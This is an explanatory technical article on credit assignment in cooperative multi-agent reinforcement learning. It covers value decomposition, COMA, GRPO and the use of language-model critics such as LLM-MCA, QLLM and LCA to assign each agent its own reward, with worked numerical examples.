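# Language-model critics that assign individual rewards in team reinforcement learning

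## Training a team from one shared reward

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents practise a task together and learn from one score for the team's result. The agents may be small neural networks that control the units of a simulated army, or language models that plan, search and write for one another. A shared score is easy to define but hard to learn from, because an agent that did the work receives the same score as one that did nothing. Language-model critics are a recent way to address this problem. A separate language model reads the record of what the team did and judges how much each agent contributed, and each agent then trains on the judgment of its own part. Researchers have worked on this problem with other methods for more than twenty years, and the newer schemes take most of their vocabulary from that work.

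### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and eventually receives a reward, a number that reflects how well things went. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, $\theta$, to increase the expected reward. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is either the next token (a word or part of one) or a whole message.

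Policy-gradient methods change the parameters directly. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give the simplest of them, REINFORCE, as

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action the agent took, and $\pi_\theta(u_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. $R_t$ is the total reward from that step onwards, usually with later rewards counting a little less. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The update therefore reinforces each action in proportion to the reward that followed it.

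The trouble is that the pushes are noisy. Suppose that one action earns 100 and another earns 101. Both get a hard push upwards, and which one gains ground in a short stretch of training depends mostly on which one the agent happened to try more often. Subtract 100.5 from every reward and the worse action now gets a small push down while the better one gets a small push up. The quantity subtracted is a baseline. It can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), and the reason takes one line: the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so

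$$\sum_u \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_u \pi_\theta(u \mid s) = 0$$

and a constant multiplied by zero adds nothing to the average update. It only reduces the scatter.

The usual baseline is the reward the agent can expect on average from its current situation. Subtracting it leaves the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than what the agent would do on average in that situation. A second neural network, called a value network, learns to predict the expected reward and so supplies the baseline. Reinforcement learning papers often call this network a "critic", but it is different from a language-model critic. The value network starts untrained and learns from the agents' own experience, while a language-model critic has already been trained on a large amount of text.

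### One score for the whole team

Suppose two language models work as a team. A planner reads a problem and writes a plan, and a solver produces the answer. The team succeeds 80% of the time when both do their jobs, 50% when only the solver does, 20% when only the planner does, and never when neither does. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate most of the problems with training from one shared reward.

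Both agents receive the same team reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If each agent does its job half the time early in training, independently of the other, runs in which the planner contributes succeed 50% of the time (the average of 0.8 and 0.2), and runs in which it does not succeed 25% of the time (the average of 0.5 and 0). The planner has only this gap of 0.25 to learn from, and the reward from any single run is just 0 or 1. Detecting the gap at two standard errors takes about 28 runs of each kind, compared with about 18 if the solver did its job every time. The solver's own trial and error adds noise to the planner's reward, and Foerster and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the number of agents grows.

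Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call the same effect spurious reward in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. An agent that sees only part of the world receives rewards that come from teammates' behaviour it never observed. They cite 1998 work by Claus and Boutilier in which agents that learned independently could not tell a teammate's exploration from chance, and failed on a problem with two agents and three actions each.

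The shared score also permits free-riding, in which an agent collects team reward while contributing little or nothing. If a planner writes an empty plan next to a competent solver, half the time it still receives a reward of 1, and each of those rewards makes empty plans more likely. The planner would still earn more on average by planning, so the team reward does not favour idleness in the long run, but it corrects idleness slowly and sometimes fails to correct it at all. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team that trains on the number of goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, shots by the weaker player lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs to improve. In their experiments, a single learner that controlled both agents settled into this pattern, with one agent active and the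 other "lazy".

An obvious remedy is to write a separate reward for each agent by hand. Foerster and colleagues object that such rewards often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice for the good of the team. Sunehag and colleagues add that shaping rewards is hard even for one agent, because only a small class of changes to the reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Both objections apply to any scheme that gives agents individual rewards, no matter who or what assigns them.

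Assigning credit within a team requires working out which agents mattered and which moments mattered. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for these two problems, structural and temporal credit assignment. A method can solve the first without solving the second. For example, it may give the planner a fair share of the reward but spread that share evenly over every token the planner wrote, including the ones that nearly made the team fail.

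Working out which step deserves credit or blame becomes more pressing as runs get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that agents which use tools commonly take 10 to 100 or more turns and 100,000 to 500,000 or more tokens, with a reward only at the end. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins the run, dozens of sound steps after it receive the same penalty. Zhang makes a similar point about teams in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), arguing that as the run grows, the part of the final reward that distinguishes one decision from the others shrinks towards the level of the noise. The argument is qualitative, with no proven rate.

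### Two ways to divide the result

The difference reward for an agent is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent, or with a default action in its place. This is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the planner and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the solver. The difference reward suits training because, as Foerster and colleagues explain, the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent did, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its difference reward also raises the team reward. Finding out what would have happened normally requires a simulator and one extra run for each agent. Where an agent cannot be removed, the method also needs a default action, which can be hard to choose.

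The two difference rewards sum to 0.9, more than the shared reward of 0.8. Together, the planner and the solver score 0.1 more than the sum of their separate results, 0.2 and 0.5. That extra 0.1 requires both agents, so each difference reward includes all of it.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the double payment. Let $v(C)$ be the result that a subset $C$ of the $n$ agents would reach. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives the value for agent $i$ as

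$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The formula averages what agent $i$ adds when it joins the team, over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. With two agents, the planner adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins after the solver, an average of 0.25. The solver adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, an average of 0.55.

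| | Planner | Solver | Sum | Team's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Shapley credits always add up to the team's reward, a property that *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls efficiency. An agent that never adds anything gets zero, and two agents that always add the same amount get the same credit. In games like this one, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger team as to a smaller one, no group could earn more by leaving and working on its own. Here the planner gets 0.25, more than the 0.2 it would earn alone.

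Shapley values add up to the team's reward, but that does not make them a better training signal than difference rewards. Half the weight in the planner's Shapley value goes to how well it does alone, which the team may not care about. If the planner changes its style so that its solo success rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the pair's success falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its Shapley value rises to 0.3 even though the team is worse off. Its difference reward correctly drops from 0.3 to 0.2. Computing Shapley values also requires a result for every subset of the team, which means four results for two agents and 1,024 for ten.

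### What researchers tried before language models

Value decomposition keeps the single team reward and trains a network to divide it among the agents. In the value-decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, each agent has its own value function, based only on what that agent has observed. Training fits the sum of these functions to the team reward, so they learn each agent's share of the credit without anyone specifying it. However, a simple sum can leave out gains from teamwork. If the planner's and solver's functions match their solo results, VDN predicts 0.7 for the pair and misses the 0.1 they gain by working together.

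*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaced VDN's sum with a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's value, so each agent can choose its own best action and the team still arrives at the best joint choice. QMIX can fit the planner and solver, and it outperformed VDN on StarCraft II tasks. It cannot exactly represent cases where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same instant, as when two agents must pick the same door.

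COMA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, estimates something close to a difference reward without any extra runs. One value network, used only in training, predicts the team's future reward for the joint action of all agents. For each agent the method then subtracts a counterfactual baseline, the average prediction over all the actions that this agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

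$$A^a = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big)$$

$Q$ is the value network's prediction, $\mathbf{u}$ the joint action, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ the actions of everyone but agent $a$, and $\tau^a$ what agent $a$ has seen and done so far. Suppose the solver does its job and the planner plans 90% of the time. The baseline is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, so a plan earns an advantage of 0.03 and an empty plan earns −0.27. These figures differ from the planner's difference reward of 0.3 because the baseline averages over the planner's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, instead of assuming the planner is absent. The method depends on the value network being right about actions that nobody took, and Rashid and colleagues consider a fully centralised network of this kind impractical to train beyond a handful of agents.

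MAPPO performs well with one reward shared by all agents, without estimating what each agent contributed. It is a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave it a value network that takes in global information during training and serves only to reduce noise. On StarCraft, MAPPO matched or beat RODE, a specialised competitor, on 10 of 14 maps with the same amount of experience. A simpler variant whose value network used only each agent's local view performed about as well.

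That result is a hard baseline for elaborate credit schemes to beat, but it comes from a favorable setting. In nearly all of these games the agents were interchangeable and shared one set of parameters, so whatever one agent learned, the others learned too. Sunehag and colleagues had already found that weight sharing helped against lazy agents. A planner and a solver with different jobs get less of that benefit, or none.

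Language models brought a further simplification. For them the value network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value network altogether. The model answers the same question many times (64 in that work), and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage by comparison with the rest of its group:

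$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This step is group normalisation. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's normalised reward, so the reward doesn't show which part of the answer mattered.

When all attempts at a question succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) observes. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts have the same result. For example, a single success in 8 attempts gets an advantage of +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a proposal to drop the division for this reason, but adds that this gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers,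 which may be the ones most worth learning from.

Zhang's survey of language-model teams finds GRPO to be the default in most of the multi-agent papers it covers. In the plain version, the whole team attempts a task several times, normalisation turns each attempt's team reward into one advantage, and every message by every agent in that attempt receives it. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, showed that this can destabilise training even before anyone asks who deserved what. Agents do not all speak in every attempt. Suppose that 6 of 8 attempts succeed, and that a checking agent speaks once in each of 4 difficult ones, of which 2 succeed. The group's mean reward is 0.75, but the checker's own mean is 0.5, so its messages receive a negative advantage on average, whatever it writes. A constant shift like this leaves the average update alone, by the argument about baselines, but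 it inflates the individual updates. Feng and colleagues show that the expected squared size of an agent's update grows with the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and spread of reward over the steps at which agent $k$ was active, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's. A correction for the correlation between reward and update remains, which they report to be usually much smaller. For the checker the factor is 1.67. Their remedy is to normalise each agent's rewards with that agent's own statistics, which brings the factor to exactly 1. On teams built from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, this raised the average score over 16 attempts by 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in multi-turn search, compared with plain GRPO.

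The fix changes the scale of the updates. All agents in an attempt still learn from the same team reward, so an idle planner in a winning attempt still gets a positive number.

### Handing the judgment to a language model

With a language-model critic, each agent can be trained on its own rewards in four steps. First, the team attempts the task, producing a record of what each agent observed, did or wrote, along with the team reward. Second, the critic reads the record and a description of the task, then judges each agent. Third, the judgments are converted into numbers, with one reward per agent or one per agent at each time step. Fourth, each agent's policy is updated on its own rewards, using any of the policy-gradient methods above. The critic is used only in training, and the finished agents work without it.

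In the simplest form of the scheme, which Nagpal and colleagues built for small neural-network agents, the policies maximise the rewards the critic assigns instead of the team reward, which is only one of the critic's inputs. VDN, QMIX and COMA all train their networks to predict the team reward, so the actual results continually correct those networks. A pretrained critic with fixed weights has no such correction built in.

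Researchers accept that risk because a language model starts with knowledge that a value network lacks. A value network starts without any concept of a warehouse, a plan or a goal, and has to infer each agent's contribution from rewards alone. When the team reward is rare, it may have almost nothing to learn from for a long time. A prompt can state the rules and the objective, and Nagpal and colleagues observe that earlier methods have no effective way to use such a description. With it, their critic can reward an agent for a useful intermediate step long before the team first succeeds. They also argue that people who inspect agents' behaviour by hand often assign credit better than existing algorithms do, and that large language models now recognise patterns well enough to stand in for those people. A language-model critic can also give reasons for its rewards, which a value network cannot.

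Language-model critics also have a practical advantage for teams of language models, because they can read actions written as text. The older methods assume a fixed list of agents with a manageable set of actions. Zhang lists how language-model teams break this assumption: actions are free text, agents have different roles, and some systems create new agents partway through a run. COMA, for example, averages over every action an agent might have taken, which makes no sense when the action is a paragraph.

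The critic's verdict may be wrong. Zhang's credit-assignment survey classes such scores as proxies until someone calibrates them against an actual intervention, such as a rerun with one message changed. In the planner and solver example, the critic typically reads a run in which both took part. The planner's difference reward depends on the 0.5 that the solver would have achieved alone, which the run doesn't show, so the critic has to estimate it from prior knowledge of planners, solvers and similar problems.

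## Asking the critic for a score for each agent

The simplest way to estimate each agent's contribution is to ask the critic for a score. Nagpal and colleagues do this in LLM-MCA (Large Language Model Multi-agent Credit Assignment). Their critic reads what every agent saw and did, along with the team reward, and gives each agent a score at each time step, which becomes that agent's reward.

Their experiments use Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, as the critic, without further training. The agents are small neural networks that learn by double DQN, which trains a network to predict the total future reward of each available action. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. Double DQN differs from the policy-gradient methods described above, but it also uses the critic's scores as reward.

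### The prompt and the answer

The critic's prompt begins with a fixed text in four parts. Nagpal and colleagues print this text for Spaceworld, a grid world they designed in which two satellite robots, Alice and Bob, carry mirror segments to goal positions on a space telescope.

| Part of the prompt | Contents for Spaceworld |
|---|---|
| Environment | The size of the grid, the starting positions, the objective, the five actions (four moves, and pick up or drop), and the rule that both robots are destroyed if they try to enter the same cell |
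| Data format | The layout of the arrays that will follow: positions of robots, segments and goals, which robot holds a segment, and the action each robot took |
| Definitions | The temporal and structural credit assignment problems, under-collaboration, over-collaboration and the "agreement problem", with examples |
| Task | The critic's role, and a request for an array of credits for each robot, one number per time step, with an explanation |

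The record of the run comes next, with the observations, actions and team reward. The critic replies in ordinary text, with the credits written as Python arrays. A small parser finds the arrays by pattern matching and then applies a normalisation step, which the paper doesn't define.

A sample answer in the paper comes from Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents can gather an apple only if the combined levels of the agents beside its tree at least equal the apple's level. The run has nine steps and ends with a team reward of 11. The critic gives Alice 3 and Bob 2 for the first step. Both get 1 for each of the next seven steps and 5 for the last.

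According to the explanation, Alice gets more credit because she contributed slightly more in the later stages, but the two arrays differ only at the first step. Nagpal and colleagues count explanations among the main advantages of their method. In this example, the explanation only helps a reader notice a problem by comparing it with the numbers. It is not a reliable account of where the numbers came from.

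The parser discards the critic's explanation, so the agents never learn from it. Small networks that read arrays of positions could hardly use it, but agents that are language models can. *LangMARL* (2026) keeps the credit as text. A central critic reads the complete run and writes feedback for each agent, and an optimiser revises each agent's policy in natural language.

A more basic problem is that Nagpal and colleagues ask the critic how much each robot's actions contributed toward reaching the goal without specifying compared with what. Zhang warns that each reference action defines a different quantity, and that one shouldn't combine them into a single number called "credit". In the earlier example, the planner's difference reward was 0.3, its Shapley value was 0.25, and its advantage for writing a plan, when it already plans 90% of the time, was only 0.03. Any of these is a fair reading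 of "contributed", and a critic could switch between them from one call to the next without breaking any instruction.

### When the critic judges, and what it knows

In the first version of LLM-MCA, the critic assigns credits at every time step during the run, and each prompt contains all the earlier ones. A run of 25 steps therefore takes 25 calls, in which the critic reads 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 steps of record in total (less if the system can reuse its processing of the earlier text). A critic called once, at the end of the run, reads 25 steps.

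Agents update their networks in batches, so they don't need the credits until the next update. Nagpal and colleagues therefore switch to a batch version, which puts one or more complete runs into a single prompt and asks for all the credits at once. They report that this greatly reduces computing time and storage, though they say the language model's slowness is still a limiting factor. They also argue that the critic judges actions better when it can see what each one led to.

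Hindsight causes a problem when combined with double DQN, which already passes later rewards back to earlier actions. Double DQN learns an action's value as the reward at that step plus the discounted rewards that follow. In the sample answer the critic also passes reward back, since its stated approach is to give more credit to the earlier actions that led to the large final reward. Ignoring the discount, Alice's first action is worth 3 + 7 + 5 = 15. That sum counts the final success in the 5 at the end, and presumably again in the 3 at the start. Moving credit from the last step to the first would do no harm, but adding it to the first without removing it from the last makes early actions look better than they were.

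The critic also sees the team reward. Nagpal and colleagues describe this as feedback for the critic, but the reward is only added to the prompt, and the critic's weights don't change when it misjudges a run. The reward is the one certain fact the critic has about the run, but it can also lead the critic to assume that everybody did well because the team won. The sample answer shows some of this reasoning. Its reason for positive credits is that Alice and Bob "worked together effectively", and it doesn't name any move that either of them made.

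Hiding the result from the critic would force it to judge the agents' conduct during the run. It would also make it possible to check whether runs with high credits tend to succeed, which can't be tested when the critic sees the result. However, a critic that misunderstood the game would then have nothing to correct it. LLM-MCA's experiments always show the critic the result, so they don't establish which arrangement trains better agents. When rewards are rare, the choice matters less early in training, because nearly every run ends in zero and the critic has to judge by conduct anyway.

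### Telling the critic what bad teamwork looks like

The prompt defines the failures that the critic should look for. Suppose that a sub-task needs $m$ agents and $j$ agents attempt it. Nagpal and colleagues call it under-collaboration when $j < m$ and over-collaboration when $j > m$, and they call the problem of settling on the right number the agreement problem. They expect under-collaboration at the start of training, and warn that strongly discouraging it leads to over-collaboration, with several agents attempting sub-tasks that one could do alone.

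Giving the critic these definitions is sensible, and it provides a common vocabulary for the explanations. But counting agents misses some of what goes wrong. In Foraging, the requirement is a sum of levels, so one strong agent may be enough where two weak ones are needed. Spaceworld is more awkward because, according to the paper, the collision rule gives one robot an incentive to stand still while the other moves both segments. Each segment then has the one robot it needs, so by the definitions there is neither under- nor over-collaboration. The idle robot is still free-riding, and the critic has to catch this through the general definition of structural credit assignment.

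Definitions like these also bring back, in a milder form, the hand-written rewards that individual credit was supposed to replace. A person decides in advance what good teamwork is, and the critic applies that definition. It is unclear how much this matters, because Nagpal and colleagues did not train agents without the definitions.

### What ties the scores to the team reward

The paper's abstract describes the critic as one that "numerically decomposes the environment reward", which, taken literally, means that the credits add up to that reward. The task part of the Spaceworld prompt does not require this. It only asks the critic to try to keep each robot's total credits below ten. Ten is the highest team reward possible in Spaceworld, so two robots could together receive almost twice that within the limit. In the Foraging answer, Alice's credits total 15 and Bob's total 14, which makes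 29 for a run whose final reward was 11.

The unexplained normalisation step may or may not fix the mismatch. Dividing all credits by a fixed number would leave the agents' preferences, and so the mismatch, unchanged. Rescaling each run's credits to the same range may make a good run and a bad run look alike. Subtracting a constant from every step's credit would change how agents value long runs relative to short ones. Scores on an arbitrary scale always raise this problem, which is one attraction of asking for rankings instead, as *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) does.

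The mathematics of the method is clearer. The real goal is to maximise the expected total of the team reward $r_k$ over the steps $k$ of a run. LLM-MCA replaces it with a surrogate objective, the expected total of the critic's credits $c_k^i$ over all steps and all $N$ agents:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r_k\Big] \quad\longrightarrow\quad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_k^i\Big]$$

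Maximizing the agents' total credit also maximizes the team reward if the credits in every run add up to that run's team reward. If nothing enforces this, the agents learn to produce runs that the critic scores highly, even if those runs earn little team reward. In Spaceworld, for example, a critic with a limit of ten per score might give each of two robots 4 for a perfect delivery, and 9 for a run in which both spend a long time carrying segments in sensible directions but never deliver them. The perfect run earns a team reward of 10 but a total credit of 8, while the failed run earns a total credit of 18, so training favours the failed run.

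That didn't happen in the published experiments, where LLM-MCA reached the maximum score in Spaceworld, so its credits must have been roughly right. The critic's judgment, informed by the team reward, kept them that way, but the procedure had no check that would have detected a game where that judgment failed.

Forcing the credits to add up to the team reward makes it hard to reward progress in failed runs. In the Foraging run, taking 11 as the total, one could scale the credits down to 5.7 for Alice and 5.3 for Bob. But if the team reward is zero, the scaled credits are all zero too, and a critic could reward a useful intermediate step only by taking the same amount away somewhere else. Nagpal and colleagues mainly hope to use a language model to give credit for intermediate steps before the first success. Exact division of the team reward conflicts with generous early reward for progress,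 and LLM-MCA gives up the exact division. A designer who wanted some of each could keep the team reward and add the critic's credits with a small weight, so that the team reward still dominates once the team succeeds.

Even a perfect division of the team reward would not guarantee good training, because the surrogate objective sums over all agents, while each agent is trained only on its own credits. Alice's network learns to raise Alice's total. If the credits must add up to a fixed amount, she can do that by taking a larger share at Bob's expense. Difference rewards don't add up to the team reward, but they still suit training.

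### The critic's unstated plan

Nagpal and colleagues examined their critic's answers and found that it often rewarded agents as though a particular robot was supposed to fetch a particular item, without telling the agents this. An agent's credit dropped sharply if it had learned a different division of labour, and the researchers report that this made training unstable. They give no figures for how often it happened.

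Scoring agents against the critic's own plan would hurt learning. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each fetch either segment, that both arrangements earn the full team reward of 10, and that the critic gives Alice 8 when she fetches the segment its plan assigns to her and 2 when she fetches the other. If the plan changes from call to call, Alice gets 8 and 2 about equally often for the same action in the same situation. Her scores then have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and none of that variation comes from what she did. If the plan never changes, the noise disappears, but the scores push Alice away from an arrangement that is just as good. Her difference reward would be the same in both arrangements.

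A second method, LLM-TACA (task and credit assignment), addresses this by having the critic output its plan. The prompt asks for each agent's task along with the credits, and the parser extracts both. Tasks are short arrays of integers. In the Foraging example, Alice's task is the cell (0, 4), where she should go to pick an apple, and Bob's is (1, 4). Each agent's network takes its task as an extra input, so the agent has access to the critic's plan for it, and credit that looked random becomes predictable.

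The finished agents have to work without a critic, so they can't depend on these inputs. During training, LLM-TACA replaces more and more of the tasks with zeros. It also raises the dropout rate on the neurons that receive them, which switches those neurons off at random more often. By the end, the agents should be able to choose their tasks from their own observations.

LLM-TACA matched or beat LLM-MCA in every game tested. It is harder to tell whether it did so by fixing the instability, because the tasks also give agents information. The critic receives the observations of the whole team, so its instructions can send an agent to something outside the agent's own view. The largest gains over LLM-MCA came in a warehouse game in which each robot sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, as one would expect if this information mattered. Another problem is that, once the tasks have faded out, the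 critic can still penalise an agent for departing from a plan the agent can no longer see. The method works only if the agents have by then settled into the division of tasks that the critic rewards, so the team also inherits any flaws in that division.

### Writing the credit function once, as code

LLM-MCA needs a language model throughout training. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, use one only before training begins, to write a short program that assigns credit from then on. *Latent Reward* uses generated code in a related way, to compute several measures of performance that then guide how the reward is redistributed. QLLM puts its program inside a value-decomposition method, in the place where QMIX has its mixing network:

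$$Q_{\text{tot}} = w_1(s)\,Q_1 + w_2(s)\,Q_2 + \dots + w_n(s)\,Q_n + b(s)$$

$Q_i$ is agent $i$'s own value function, as in VDN. The program computes the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ from the global state $s$ (for instance, the positions of all players and the ball), using no trainable parameters.

One language model, the coder, gets a description of the game and of every position in the state vector, and writes three candidate functions. A program runs each candidate once on some available states and sends any error message back to the coder for correction. A second language model, the evaluator, picks the best candidate by reading the code, without looking at how well agents train with it. The coder uses that choice as a reference in the next round, and the full method runs for three rounds. On two StarCraft maps, functions from a single attempt with no evaluator did only slightly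 better than QMIX and clearly worse than the full method. In a simple game of tag, a single attempt was enough.

The method needs only nine candidates, three selections and a few corrections for the whole of training. A critic that judged every step would need 2 million calls in the StarCraft experiments, one for each training step. Li and colleagues put one round of code generation at about 15 minutes, so three rounds would take roughly 45 minutes. Having no mixing network to train saved more time than that, cutting the average training time from about 9.05 hours for QMIX to 5.38.

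The more important difference from LLM-MCA is what the agents learn from. QLLM trains the agents' value functions so that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ matches a target $y$, made up of the actual team reward plus the predicted value of the next state. The language model decides how the team's result is divided, and the result itself still comes from the game. For one sample, the slope of the squared error with respect to agent $i$'s value is

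$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Q_i}\,(y - Q_{\text{tot}})^2 = -2\,(y - Q_{\text{tot}})\, w_i(s)$$

so the weight determines how much of each correction reaches each agent.

The drawback is that, within a given state, $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is only a weighted sum, so, like VDN, it can't represent the extra 0.1 that the planner and solver gain by working together. Li and colleagues argue that a weighted sum is a good approximation near the best joint action, but their derivation takes derivatives with respect to the actions, which are discrete in their test games.

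The test run catches a function that crashes, but one that runs and is wrong can pass every check. This appears to have happened with the function printed as an example of interpretability, which is for a football game with three attackers against one defender. The description given to the coder encodes possession of the ball in three numbers. The first means that nobody has the ball and the second that "our" team does, but the code treats the first as meaning that our team has it. It also looks for the ball holder's identity in four positions that the description marks as invalid.

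Suppose an attacker has the ball 0.5 from the goal, two teammates are also 0.5 from the goal and 0.2 from the ball, and the goalkeeper is far behind at the other end. The function was meant to give the ball holder about 97% of the weight. As printed, it treats our team as not having the ball, so it applies its rule for defending and gives the holder about 31%. The holder's value function then receives less than a third of the intended correction.

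Even so, Li and colleagues report that QLLM beat its competitors in their football games. Perhaps the experiments used a different version of the function, or the exact weights matter less than the paper suggests. The printed function ends in a softmax, which makes all the weights positive, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's, as in QMIX. Wrong but positive weights change how fast each agent learns, but not the direction.

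A negative weight would be far worse, and QLLM allows one because it lets the weights take any value. Suppose the program gives an agent a weight of −0.5, and one of the agent's actions brings the team 1 point more than another. To fit the results, training must make the agent's value for the better action 2 points lower than its value for the other. The agent picks the action with the highest value, so it learns to choose the worse one, and more training strengthens that preference.

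A critic that misjudges a run gives wrong rewards for that run but may judge the next one correctly. An error in the code recurs every time the game enters the same situation. However, the football function is about 25 lines long, and one test on a state where our team has the ball would have exposed the mistake before training.

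## Asking the critic for comparisons and learning a reward from them

A critic that makes comparisons doesn't have to choose a scale. It only judges whether one situation is better for the team than another, and a researcher can ask the same question several times and count the answers. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* uses these answers in a method called LLM-guided credit assignment (LCA). LCA extends to teams a method that Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried on single agents in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, and most of the detailed evidence about how the rankings behave comes from that earlier work.

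### From a pair of observations to a reward

LCA takes pairs of consecutive moments in a run and describes both in words from one agent's point of view. In Spaceworld, for example, it describes each pair once with Alice as the agent being judged and Bob as "the teammate", and again with their roles swapped. The critic then answers whether the agent's action helped the team towards its goal. LCA ranks the later observation above the earlier one if the answer is yes, and below it if the answer is no.

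The rankings become the training data for a scoring network $\sigma_i$, one for each agent $i$ (here $\sigma$ is a score and not a standard deviation). The link between scores and rankings is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the probability that the critic ranks observation $o'$ above observation $o$ to be

$$P(o' \succ o) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma_i(o') - \sigma_i(o))}}$$

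Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities match the critic's answers as closely as possible. If a share $q$ of the answers favours $o'$, and $d$ is the gap in scores, the quantity to minimise for that pair is

$$-q \ln P - (1-q)\ln(1-P), \quad\text{which is lowest at } P = q, \text{ or } d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

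Suppose the researcher asks the critic four times. The best-fitting reward gap is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, if three answers favour $o'$, and zero if they split two and two.

Each agent's reward is then the change in its own score:

$$r_i = \sigma_i(o'_i) - \sigma_i(o_i)$$

A three-to-one vote in favour of Alice's move gives her a reward of about 1.10, a three-to-one vote against it gives her about −1.10, and a tie, which reflects the critic's uncertainty, gives her zero. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that the scores of two states converge as the ranking between them approaches an even split, and they consider this the method's main attraction.

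The formula has no finite solution for a unanimous vote ($q = 1$), because the fit keeps improving as the gap widens. The size of the reward then depends on when training stops and how the network is built. A single query is always unanimous, so asking the critic once doesn't show how uncertain it is about any individual ranking.

In practice one network has to fit all the pairs together, which reduces the effect of the critic's errors in two ways. First, contradictory rankings cancel out. If the critic ranks B above A, C above B and A above C, each by three to one, no set of scores can satisfy all three rankings, and the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. Second, correct rankings of similar pairs outweigh scattered mistakes. In a grid world with one locked door, the open model Llama-3 70B ranked 89% of 1,000 pairs correctly, and the scoring network trained on its rankings got 97%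 right. The smaller Llama-3 8B ranked 54% correctly, barely above chance, and its scoring network reached only 55%.

Rewarding the change in score also stops an agent from collecting reward by going back and forth. The rewards over a run add up to the final score minus the starting score, because the scores in between cancel. Under LCA, a Spaceworld robot that carries a segment out and back to where it began, without delivering it, earns zero total reward.

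However, the size of the reward reflects how sure the critic was, not how much the action mattered. Suppose the critic agrees four times out of four that a step towards a segment helps, but only three times out of four that Alice should let Bob pass first at a narrow point, where a collision would destroy both robots. The routine step then earns a larger reward than the decision that prevented the collision. Lin and colleagues accurately describe large values as more confident rankings, but confidence is a poor measure of credit when the obvious actions are not the important ones.

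### Judging an agent as if its partner were competent

LCA's prompt tells the critic to assume that the teammates will act as well as they can, so that it doesn't reward an agent for doing a lazy partner's work. Suppose Alice stands next to one segment and Bob idles next to the other. If the critic assumed Bob would stay idle, the team's best option would be for Alice to fetch both segments, and the critic would approve each step she took towards Bob's. Alice would learn to do both jobs, and Bob would get little practice because she would finish the work without him, as in the football example of Sunehag and colleagues.

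With this instruction, the critic assumes that Bob is about to pick up his own segment, so it treats Alice's walk across the grid as wasted effort and ranks it as unhelpful. Alice earns reward only for doing her half of a sensible division of labour, even while Bob is still failing to do his.

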